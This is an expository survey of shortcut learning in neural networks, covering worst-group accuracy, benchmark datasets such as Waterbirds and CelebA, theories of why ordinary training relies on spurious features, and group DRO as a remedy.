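# Group-robust and disentanglement methods against shortcut learning in neural networks

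## What is a shortcut, and how is reliance on one measured?

A neural network that sorts photographs learns from examples that people have marked with the right answer, called a *label*. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, but doesn't specify how the network should arrive at an answer. If most pictures of ducks also show water, the network may well learn to identify ducks by detecting water. This method works for most of those pictures but fails for a picture of a duck on a lawn.

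The water here is a *shortcut feature* because it goes along with the label in the training data but does not define the label, and may stop predicting it elsewhere. The duck's bill and feet are *core features* because they make the picture a picture of a duck. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls shortcut features "bias attributes" and core features "intrinsic attributes." "Spurious feature" is another common term for a shortcut feature.

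The ordinary way to train a network is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. Take n training examples, each with an input x and a label y. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the network is on one example, and θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. ERM looks for the θ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

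The factor 1/n gives every example the same weight, so a kind of picture that makes up 1% of the data supplies only 1% of the terms in the sum. A rule that fails on all of those pictures can still have a fairly low average loss.

### One problem under several names

Separate research communities have studied this problem independently and used different terms for it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) say in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that this makes the literature hard to survey.

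"Spurious correlation" comes from statistics, where it means an association that is not causal. "Dataset bias" comes from computer vision and refers to how people collected the data. "Clever Hans behaviour" comes from animal psychology and is named after a horse that seemed to understand human language, until investigators found that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. "Simplicity bias" is the tendency of neural networks to favour simple patterns over complex ones even when both predict the label equally well. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add "group robustness", which has roots in work on fairness between populations.

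These terms overlap heavily but are not synonyms. A spurious correlation is a property of the data. Shortcut learning happens when a network comes to depend on that correlation, and simplicity bias is one proposed reason why it does.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of shortcuts. Some come from correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how the data were sampled, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature. Shortcuts of the first kind are more disputed and harder to call mistakes, because the correlation is real and often useful.

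### Groups, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers sort examples by whether the shortcut points to the correct label. It does in *bias-aligned* examples, such as a waterbird on water, but points to a wrong label in *bias-conflicting* examples, such as a waterbird on land. Examples can be divided more finely into *groups*, each containing all examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A *group label* is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to.

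Write n for the number of test examples, n_g for the number in group g, and acc_g for the share of that group which the model gets right. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\,\text{acc}_g$$

The average weights each group by its size, so a small group can do terribly without moving it much. Here is an invented example, a bird classifier tested on 1,000 pictures:

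| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 720 | 713 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Waterbird on water | 230 | 227 | 99% |
| **All pictures** | **1,000** | **950** | **95%** |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 5%. It classifies waterbirds on land much less accurately than a coin toss would, because it relies mostly on the background.

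Worst-group accuracy can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if some bias-conflicting examples exist. Ye and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of a spurious attribute, which must occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a perfect correlation can still be spurious, which seems right. If every waterbird in a test set is on water and every landbird is on land, two of the four groups are empty, and worst-group accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on the background.

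### The benchmark datasets

Five datasets are used often in this field. The first three took their standard form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) and are still in regular use. For example, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests on all three.

Sagawa and colleagues built the **Waterbirds** dataset by cutting birds out of photographs, using outlines that came with the collection, and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

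**CelebA** is a large set of celebrity face photographs. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the shortcut is gender. Hair color and gender are naturally correlated in the photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

In **MultiNLI**, a language task, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In the examples that crowd workers wrote for the dataset, contradiction is correlated with negation. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis as the shortcut. The official test set can only be scored through an online leaderboard, which doesn't report accuracy for each group, so they pooled the public data and reshuffled it into their own training, validation and test sets.

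The training groups, with sizes as *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists them, are:

| Dataset | Label | First shortcut value | Second shortcut value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
| CelebA | Dark hair | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation |
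| MultiNLI | Entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation |

The shortcut is more clearly defined in Waterbirds than in CelebA or MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, each background goes with one kind of bird, so examples split cleanly into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting. In CelebA, nearly all the men have dark hair, but so do most of the women, and dark-haired women are the largest group. In MultiNLI, about 76% of the training hypotheses that contain a negation word are contradictions, yet most contradictions contain no such word.

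Ordinary training does badly on the worst group in all three datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard pretrained networks with ERM, average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively.

The other two datasets let researchers vary the strength of the correlation, or simply make it very strong. **Colored MNIST** assigns a colour to each digit from 0 to 9 in a set of handwritten digits, so that nearly every zero is, say, red. Lee and colleagues' version has ten colours and 55,000 training images, of which 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% are bias-conflicting. At the 0.5% setting, 249 images have an unexpected colour. Other papers build the dataset somewhat differently, so scores from two papers are not always comparable.

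**Biased FFHQ** (BFFHQ), introduced by *BiaSwap* (2021), is a selection of real faces from a public set of 70,000 portraits. The task is to tell young people (aged 10 to 29) from old ones (40 to 59). The shortcut is gender, because nearly all the young people in the training data are women and nearly all the old ones are men. Lee and colleagues' version has 19,200 training images, of which 96 are bias-conflicting.

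### Three kinds of test set

A model's average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the test set. Three mixes are common, and the invented bird classifier from the table shows how average accuracy differs between them if accuracy within each group stays fixed.

The model scores 95% on test data with the *same correlation as in training*. Most machine learning uses this kind of test by default. It shows how the model will do on data that resembles the training data, but it cannot distinguish a model that recognises birds from one that recognises lakes.

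A *balanced* test set has equally many pictures from each group, so the background carries no information about the bird. On this set, the score drops to about 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A low score may be a sign of reliance on the background, but it may also mean that the task is hard.

An *inverted* test set reverses the correlation, so that most waterbirds stand on land. The classifier scores about 28% on it. A model that had learned nothing would score around 50%, so a score well below that means the model is relying on a cue that now points to the wrong class. The inverted set is the most sensitive of the three, but it is also the least like the data a deployed model is likely to encounter, and a model that had learned the shortcut backwards would score very well on it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical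 Imaging*, therefore look for performance that stays steady across test sets.

Their results also show that comparing scores on the original and balanced test sets can fail to reveal reliance on a shortcut. An ERM chest X-ray model, trained on data that tied the diagnosis to the patient's sex, had an AUROC (a ranking score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) of 79 on both of those sets but 46 on the inverted one. Their "original" set is the test set that came with the data, and it may not have the 95% correlation that they built into the training images.

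Worst-group accuracy avoids much of this trouble because it does not depend on the mix. The bird classifier scores 5% on its worst group in all three test sets. The mix does affect how precisely that accuracy can be measured. With only 20 waterbirds on land, one picture changes the score by five percentage points. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class in the Waterbirds test set, which has 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water. They computed "average accuracy" by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* data. A Waterbirds average therefore estimates the model's accuracy under the training correlation, even though the test backgrounds are balanced.

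CelebA's test set has 180 images of blond men, and more could not be created. A more carefully tuned ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so a gap of two or three points between two methods may well be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about whether to include the bias-aligned half of a balanced test set. For BFFHQ, Lee and colleagues test only on bias-conflicting faces, because a biased classifier gets the aligned faces right anyway, which inflates its score. But leaving out the aligned faces can hide a drop in accuracy on them. *BiaSwap* reports both halves, including for "learning from failure", a method that gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces from 51.03% to 55.61%, but lowered it on the bias-aligned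 faces from 98.60% to 59.85%.

### Deciding which feature is the shortcut

All of these measurements assume that somebody has already decided which feature is core and which is the shortcut. That decision depends on the task. In Waterbirds the task is to name the bird, so the background is the shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to classify the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut.

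Whether a correlation will hold also depends on where the model is used, and no correlation holds under every imaginable distribution of data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the phase of the moon, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. Yet it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

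Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out what "spurious" meant in each. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. The next, given in 104, was that it is irrelevant to the task. Other reasons were that a human would not use it or that it does harm, and a paper could give more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and mostly reflects what the developer or user wants.

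*ZIN* (2022) proves that for any joint distribution of inputs and labels, a different data-generating process could have produced the same distribution with different features in the stable and spurious roles. The paper includes a version of the coloured digits in which colour is the feature to keep and shape is the one to ignore. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two processes, because both produce the same distribution. Identifying the shortcut therefore requires something beyond the labelled examples, such as group labels or an assumption. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that the shortcut is whichever feature is easier for the network to learn.

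## Why does ordinary training fail on examples that break the shortcut?

Networks trained with ERM often rely on shortcuts, and this has three separate causes. First, a rule that uses the shortcut can have a lower average loss than one that uses the core feature. Second, gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting the network's numbers in small steps, can learn the shortcut first, leaving little training signal for learning anything else. Third, when many rules fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends to reach one that uses the shortcut. These causes often act together, but they need different remedies.

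### The objective

A training set might contain 1,000 images of birds, of which 950 are bias-aligned and 50 are bias-conflicting. One rule classifies the images using only the background, while another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

| Rule | Correct on 950 aligned | Correct on 50 conflicting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 950 | 0 | 95% |
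| Core feature only | 855 | 45 | 90% |

The shortcut rule makes 50 mistakes and the core-feature rule makes 100, so the shortcut has the lower average error. Collecting more images in the same proportions would not change that. Combining the two cues would not change it either if they err independently. When they disagree, the background is right about two times in three, so following the background still minimises average error.

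Tuning a model on ordinary held-out data can have a similar effect. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. They proved that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the spurious correlation the model learns. A slightly weaker penalty would therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut but raise test loss on data like the training data.

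The natural remedy is to give conflicting examples more weight in training. If the 50 conflicting images together had as much weight as the 950 aligned ones, the shortcut rule would score 50% and the core-feature rule 90%.

But this account only works if the core feature predicts the label imperfectly. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, so a rule based on the bird could in principle make no mistakes, and average error would then favour that rule. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ERM fails on such tasks anyway, so something other than the objective must contribute to the failure.

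### The order of learning

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined precisely in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If positive values go with one class and negative values with the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

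Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features the networks relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' AUC, a ranking score, from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance. Shuffling all the complex features left it at 1.0. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

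The same thing happened with images. Each picture in one dataset was a handwritten zero stacked on a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one stacked on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly, but they used only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles made no difference, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

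Simplicity bias can also raise average error. In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% predictive, while each complex feature was 100% predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help. The training objective can't explain this result, because a rule based on the complex features would have had a lower average error.

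Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The proof covers a simple feature, a three-band feature and a short run of training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that simplicity bias describes only early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. Another weakness is that most of the evidence came from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a "feature". They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

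*Gradient starvation* is a possible answer to the question of why the other feature doesn't catch up. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory. It concerns cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With a label y of +1 or −1 and a network output f, the loss on one example and the size of its pull on the output are

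$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-yf}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

The product yf is the example's *margin*. It is positive when the network is right, and large when the network is also confident. At a margin of 0 the pull is 0.5, but at a margin of 5 it is about 0.007, or 75 times weaker. Once the background alone gives the 950 aligned images large margins, those images exert almost no pull towards learning about birds, and only the 50 conflicting images still exert a substantial pull.

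Under Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition of starvation, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength interact during training. The proof assumes two classes and the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime, in which a network is so wide that its parameters barely move and its output is nearly a linear function of them. In a small two-dimensional experiment outside that regime, shifting the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes made the network ignore one of the two axes. Longer training, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did not fix this, but their own remedy, *spectral decoupling*, did. It penalises the square of the network's output, which stops confidence based on the stronger feature from growing and gives the network time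 to learn the weaker one.

#### Predictive versus easy to extract

Networks can favor a feature for reasons other than its simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two features and varied both properties separately, for example by multiplying one feature by a larger number. They then compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a shortcut may be optimal.

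When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied on it too heavily even though it was only 85% predictive. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks with ReLU units were more biased than purely linear ones.

Their theory, for very wide two-layer networks, suggests that a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ rises with its predictivity. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is 85% predictive than to a core feature that is 90% predictive once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes little variation within each class, so this threshold is only a rough estimate.

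Image networks seem to rely more on features that fill more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square. The colours of both shapes carried information about the label, but the network relied more on the larger shape. On Waterbirds, removing patches of the background, enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on images where the bird and background conflict. Backgrounds may be effective shortcuts partly because they take up so much of the picture.

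#### Does the core feature ever catch up?

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a more precise theoretical account of when an early lead lasts. In its data, the label depends on whether two coordinates differ, so neither is informative by itself. A third coordinate, the shortcut, equals the label on all but a fraction λ of examples. The network has two layers of trainable weights and is trained with the logistic loss given above, using fresh data at every step.

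They proved that the shortcut grows exponentially fast at first. The core feature grows at a comparable rate but starts far behind. The aligned examples then acquire large margins, which suppresses the core feature's growth, much as gradient starvation predicts. As the number of input dimensions grows, a network trained for long enough to learn the core feature alone approaches 100% accuracy on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones.

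This proof requires conflicting examples to become vanishingly rare. When they made up a large enough fixed share in simulations, the core feature did catch up, with some neurons specialising in it while others kept the shortcut. An idealised calculation for a single neuron gives the core feature's growth rate as

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is about 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so catching up takes at least three times as long in the second case. This suggests that a network can learn the core feature even while relying on a shortcut, which would directly affect last-layer retraining.

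Other recent work also makes the outcome depend on the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in the NTK regime, that the shortcut is the faster of the two early in training if

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1) > \beta^{c}$$

Here β^s and β^c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature.

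*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the training labels. A simple shortcut rule has a short description, but its exceptions have to be listed separately. That list grows with the dataset, while the description of a complex rule stays the same length, so with enough data the complex rule compresses the labels better. Networks followed this pattern on the paper's partly artificial benchmark. More data can therefore help with simplicity bias, but it cannot help when the objective itself favours the shortcut.

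The choice of optimiser may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, learns richer features than plain gradient descent and does better on several datasets with spurious correlations. But switching to Adam did not help in the two-dimensional experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias under several optimisers.

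If the order of learning is the problem, a remedy should hold back the feature the network learns first. Spectral decoupling does this by limiting the network's confidence. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a more direct method, which trains a network, identifies the strongest directions in its weights, and then trains again while blocking updates along those directions. This can uncover more features without group labels, but it does not show which of them is core. Training several networks and combining their predictions is not enough, since Shah and colleagues found that all of them learned the same simple feature.

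### The choice among perfect fits

Large networks can usually classify every training example correctly, and many different settings of their weights do so. Which one does training reach? For a linear model, theory has a clear answer. Gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights after the last training mistake has gone, because doing so still lowers the loss a little. The direction of the weights slowly approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*, the smallest weights w that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

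$$\min_{w}\ \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

A two-feature example shows how this can favour a shortcut. Suppose the sign of the core feature always matches the label. Most training images with label +1 are aligned, with a weak core feature (0.2) and a strong shortcut feature (1). The few conflicting images with that label happen to have a strong core feature (1), and their shortcut feature is −1. Images with label −1 have the same values with the signs reversed.

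| Weights (core, shortcut) | Squared size | Margin, aligned | Margin, clear conflicting | Margin, new unclear conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 25 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (1.67, 0.67) | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |

Both sets of weights classify the training data perfectly. With the core feature alone, the model needs a weight of 5 because 0.2 is a faint signal. Using the shortcut as well allows much smaller weights, so the second row is the maximum-margin solution. But this solution gives a new conflicting image with a core feature of 0.2 a negative margin, so the model misclassifies it. Repeating the conflicting images a hundred times would not change the solution, because it doesn't depend on the number of images in each group.

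#### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of imbalance *geometric skew*. It arises because real examples vary in difficulty. If the core feature is always exactly +1 or −1, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, however strong the correlation. In handwritten digits and small photographs, they found that fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample includes more hard cases. Fitting the small conflicting group with the core feature therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the large aligned group, and using the shortcut reduces the weights needed for the aligned group.

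The smaller the weights needed to fit the conflicting group, relative to those needed to fit all the data, the more weight the classifier must put on the shortcut. This has been proved for linear classifiers when the core feature is perfectly predictive and the shortcut takes two values and is independent of the core feature within each class. The failure therefore occurs even in a deliberately easy setting.

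*Statistical skew* arises because examples aligned with the shortcut outnumber those that break it, and training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. If a share p of them is aligned, the net update to the shortcut's weight is proportional to p − (1 − p), or 0.9 when p is 95%. Later updates can reverse this effect, but they shrink as the loss falls. Even in a dataset where the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, the shortcut's relative contribution declines only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

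To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, then duplicated the aligned ones until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, yet the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. Reweighting should counter statistical skew because it rebalances the two groups' influence early in training, but it would not remove geometric skew.

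#### Why larger models can do worse

That limit on reweighting helps explain a surprising result in Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds, with a loss that gave each group the same total weight. As the models grew, average test error fell but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, worst-group error went from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data. Larger size increased worst-group error only with reweighting. Under plain ERM, worst-group error was high for both small and large models.

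Their explanation is that large models *memorise* some training examples, fitting them through incidental details that don't help on new images. Memorising an example takes extra weight, so the solution with the smallest weights memorises as few as possible. In the example of 1,000 images, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 images, while one that relies on a 90% accurate core feature has to memorise 100. A small model cannot memorise either set, and reweighting heavily penalises its errors on the conflicting images.

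Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with many noise features. If the shortcut is almost noiseless, the core feature is noisy and at least 2,000 in every 2,001 examples are aligned, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds. Those conditions are extreme, but the same pattern appeared in simulations where 90% of examples were aligned. With balanced groups, larger models did better on the worst group.

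This suggests discarding data instead of reweighting it. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the training images, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%. Discarding aligned images leaves fewer that a model relying on the core feature would have to memorise. Reweighting has no such effect once a linear model can fit all the training data, because the maximum-margin solution is the same for any positive weights.

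#### When the core feature is perfect

The memorisation argument assumes a noisy core feature, an assumption Puli and colleagues removed. In their main experiment, each of 1,000 training examples had 300 input values. One was the core feature, which always equalled the label. Another was the shortcut, which was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. A linear model trained with cross-entropy reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

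A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives an aligned example a margin of 1, while the core feature needs a weight of 1 to do the same. The model can then use the noise values to fit the conflicting examples one by one, because there are few of them. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is large enough, conflicting examples make up less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough noise dimensions. Their model had fewer weights than training examples, so this can happen without an oversized model.

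They propose replacing large margins with *uniform* ones. In this task, a model that gives every example the same margin must rely only on the core feature, because using the shortcut would give aligned examples larger margins than conflicting ones. They tested four losses that penalise margins beyond a certain point, including spectral decoupling. With group labels available for tuning, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA. Each figure averages only two runs, and the ERM result on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the CelebA gain is less certain.

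ERM's score on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both keep margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) offers a related explanation from Colored MNIST, in which misclassified conflicting examples cause large updates that can reset a neuron's growing reliance on colour.

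Controlling margins is not a complete solution, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters, most of them aligned with the shortcut. They used squared error, which does not reward ever-larger margins, and the shortcut still dominated. Adding the spectral-decoupling penalty left the relative weights of the features unchanged. For clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster k is

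$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With m_k = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a cluster holding 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.66 and one holding 5% gets 0.09. With no variance, both get a weight of 1. This may also be why Hermann and colleagues, who assumed very little variance, found no availability bias in linear networks.

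Lim and colleagues' result is compatible with the maximum-margin account, although they present it as a correction. In the task that Puli and colleagues studied, the core feature can give every example the same margin. No linear rule can do that in noisy clusters, so the learned rule is a compromise on which the more numerous examples have more influence. Margin control should therefore work best when the core feature is nearly noiseless. When it is noisy, the balance between the groups has to change as well.

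## What can training do when every example's group is known?

If every training example has a group label, training can penalize mistakes on waterbirds on land more than mistakes on waterbirds on water. Group DRO does this by changing the objective so that training lowers the loss of the worst-performing group. Rebalancing keeps the ordinary objective but changes how often each group appears or how much weight it gets. Both methods need the labels only for training and for choosing among trained models, so the finished network can classify a picture without a group label.

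### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) prepares a model for data that differ from the training data. It defines an *uncertainty set* of distributions that the model might encounter, then looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst of them. If the set is too broad, such as every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data, the worst one may never occur, and guarding against it makes the model needlessly pessimistic.

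Group DRO uses the group labels to keep the set realistic. Sagawa and colleagues adapted it to large neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Their uncertainty set contains every possible mixture of the groups in the training data. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g, and q_g for that group's share of the mixture. With m groups, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1$$

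For a fixed model, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number when all the weight is on the group with the largest loss. The worst mixture is therefore a single group, and the objective simplifies to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.3. A test set with equal shares of each group has an average loss of 0.525. The worst possible test set contains only the third group and has a loss of 1.5. Reducing the third group's loss lowers the highest loss any mixture can have, so training doesn't require knowing the future mixture.

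An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every group and adjusts the weights gradually. In its basic form, it draws one example from a random group at each step and updates that group's weight. With a batch of examples, it can update all the groups together:

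1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network, with each group's loss multiplied by its new weight.

Here is one update for the four losses above, starting from equal weights of 0.25:

| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight, η = 1 | New weight, η = 0.01 |
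|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.249 |
| Landbird on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.249 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.55 | 0.252 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.17 | 0.249 |

With a step size of 1, a single unlucky batch could shift most of the weight to one group. Practical step sizes are much smaller, usually 0.01 or 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, a hundred steps at 0.01 would still have exactly the same effect as one step at 1. In practice the losses change, because the extra weight makes the network improve on waterbirds on land, and the weight then gradually shifts to whichever group has become the worst.

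The algorithm's extra bookkeeping changes the running time by less than 5% for a given number of passes through the data. Sagawa and colleagues proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps when the loss is *convex*, meaning bowl-shaped as a function of the model's parameters. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them comes from experiments.

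### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues first fine-tuned the same pretrained networks with ERM and with group DRO, using standard settings and training until the networks fitted the data. On CelebA, group DRO made no difference to worst-group accuracy. It helped a great deal once they used strong weight decay or early stopping to limit how closely the networks could fit the training data.

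| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard settings | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong weight decay | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. If every example's loss is close to zero, every group's loss is too, and the maximum is as small as the average. The factors exp(η × L_g) are then all close to 1, so the group weights stop changing, and the gradients are too small to change the network much. The network still fails on new pictures of blond men, but group DRO uses only the training loss, which doesn't reflect that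 failure.

Strong weight decay prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. ERM sacrificed accuracy on the small groups, and its worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. Group DRO achieved 97.5% and 93.4%. Weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

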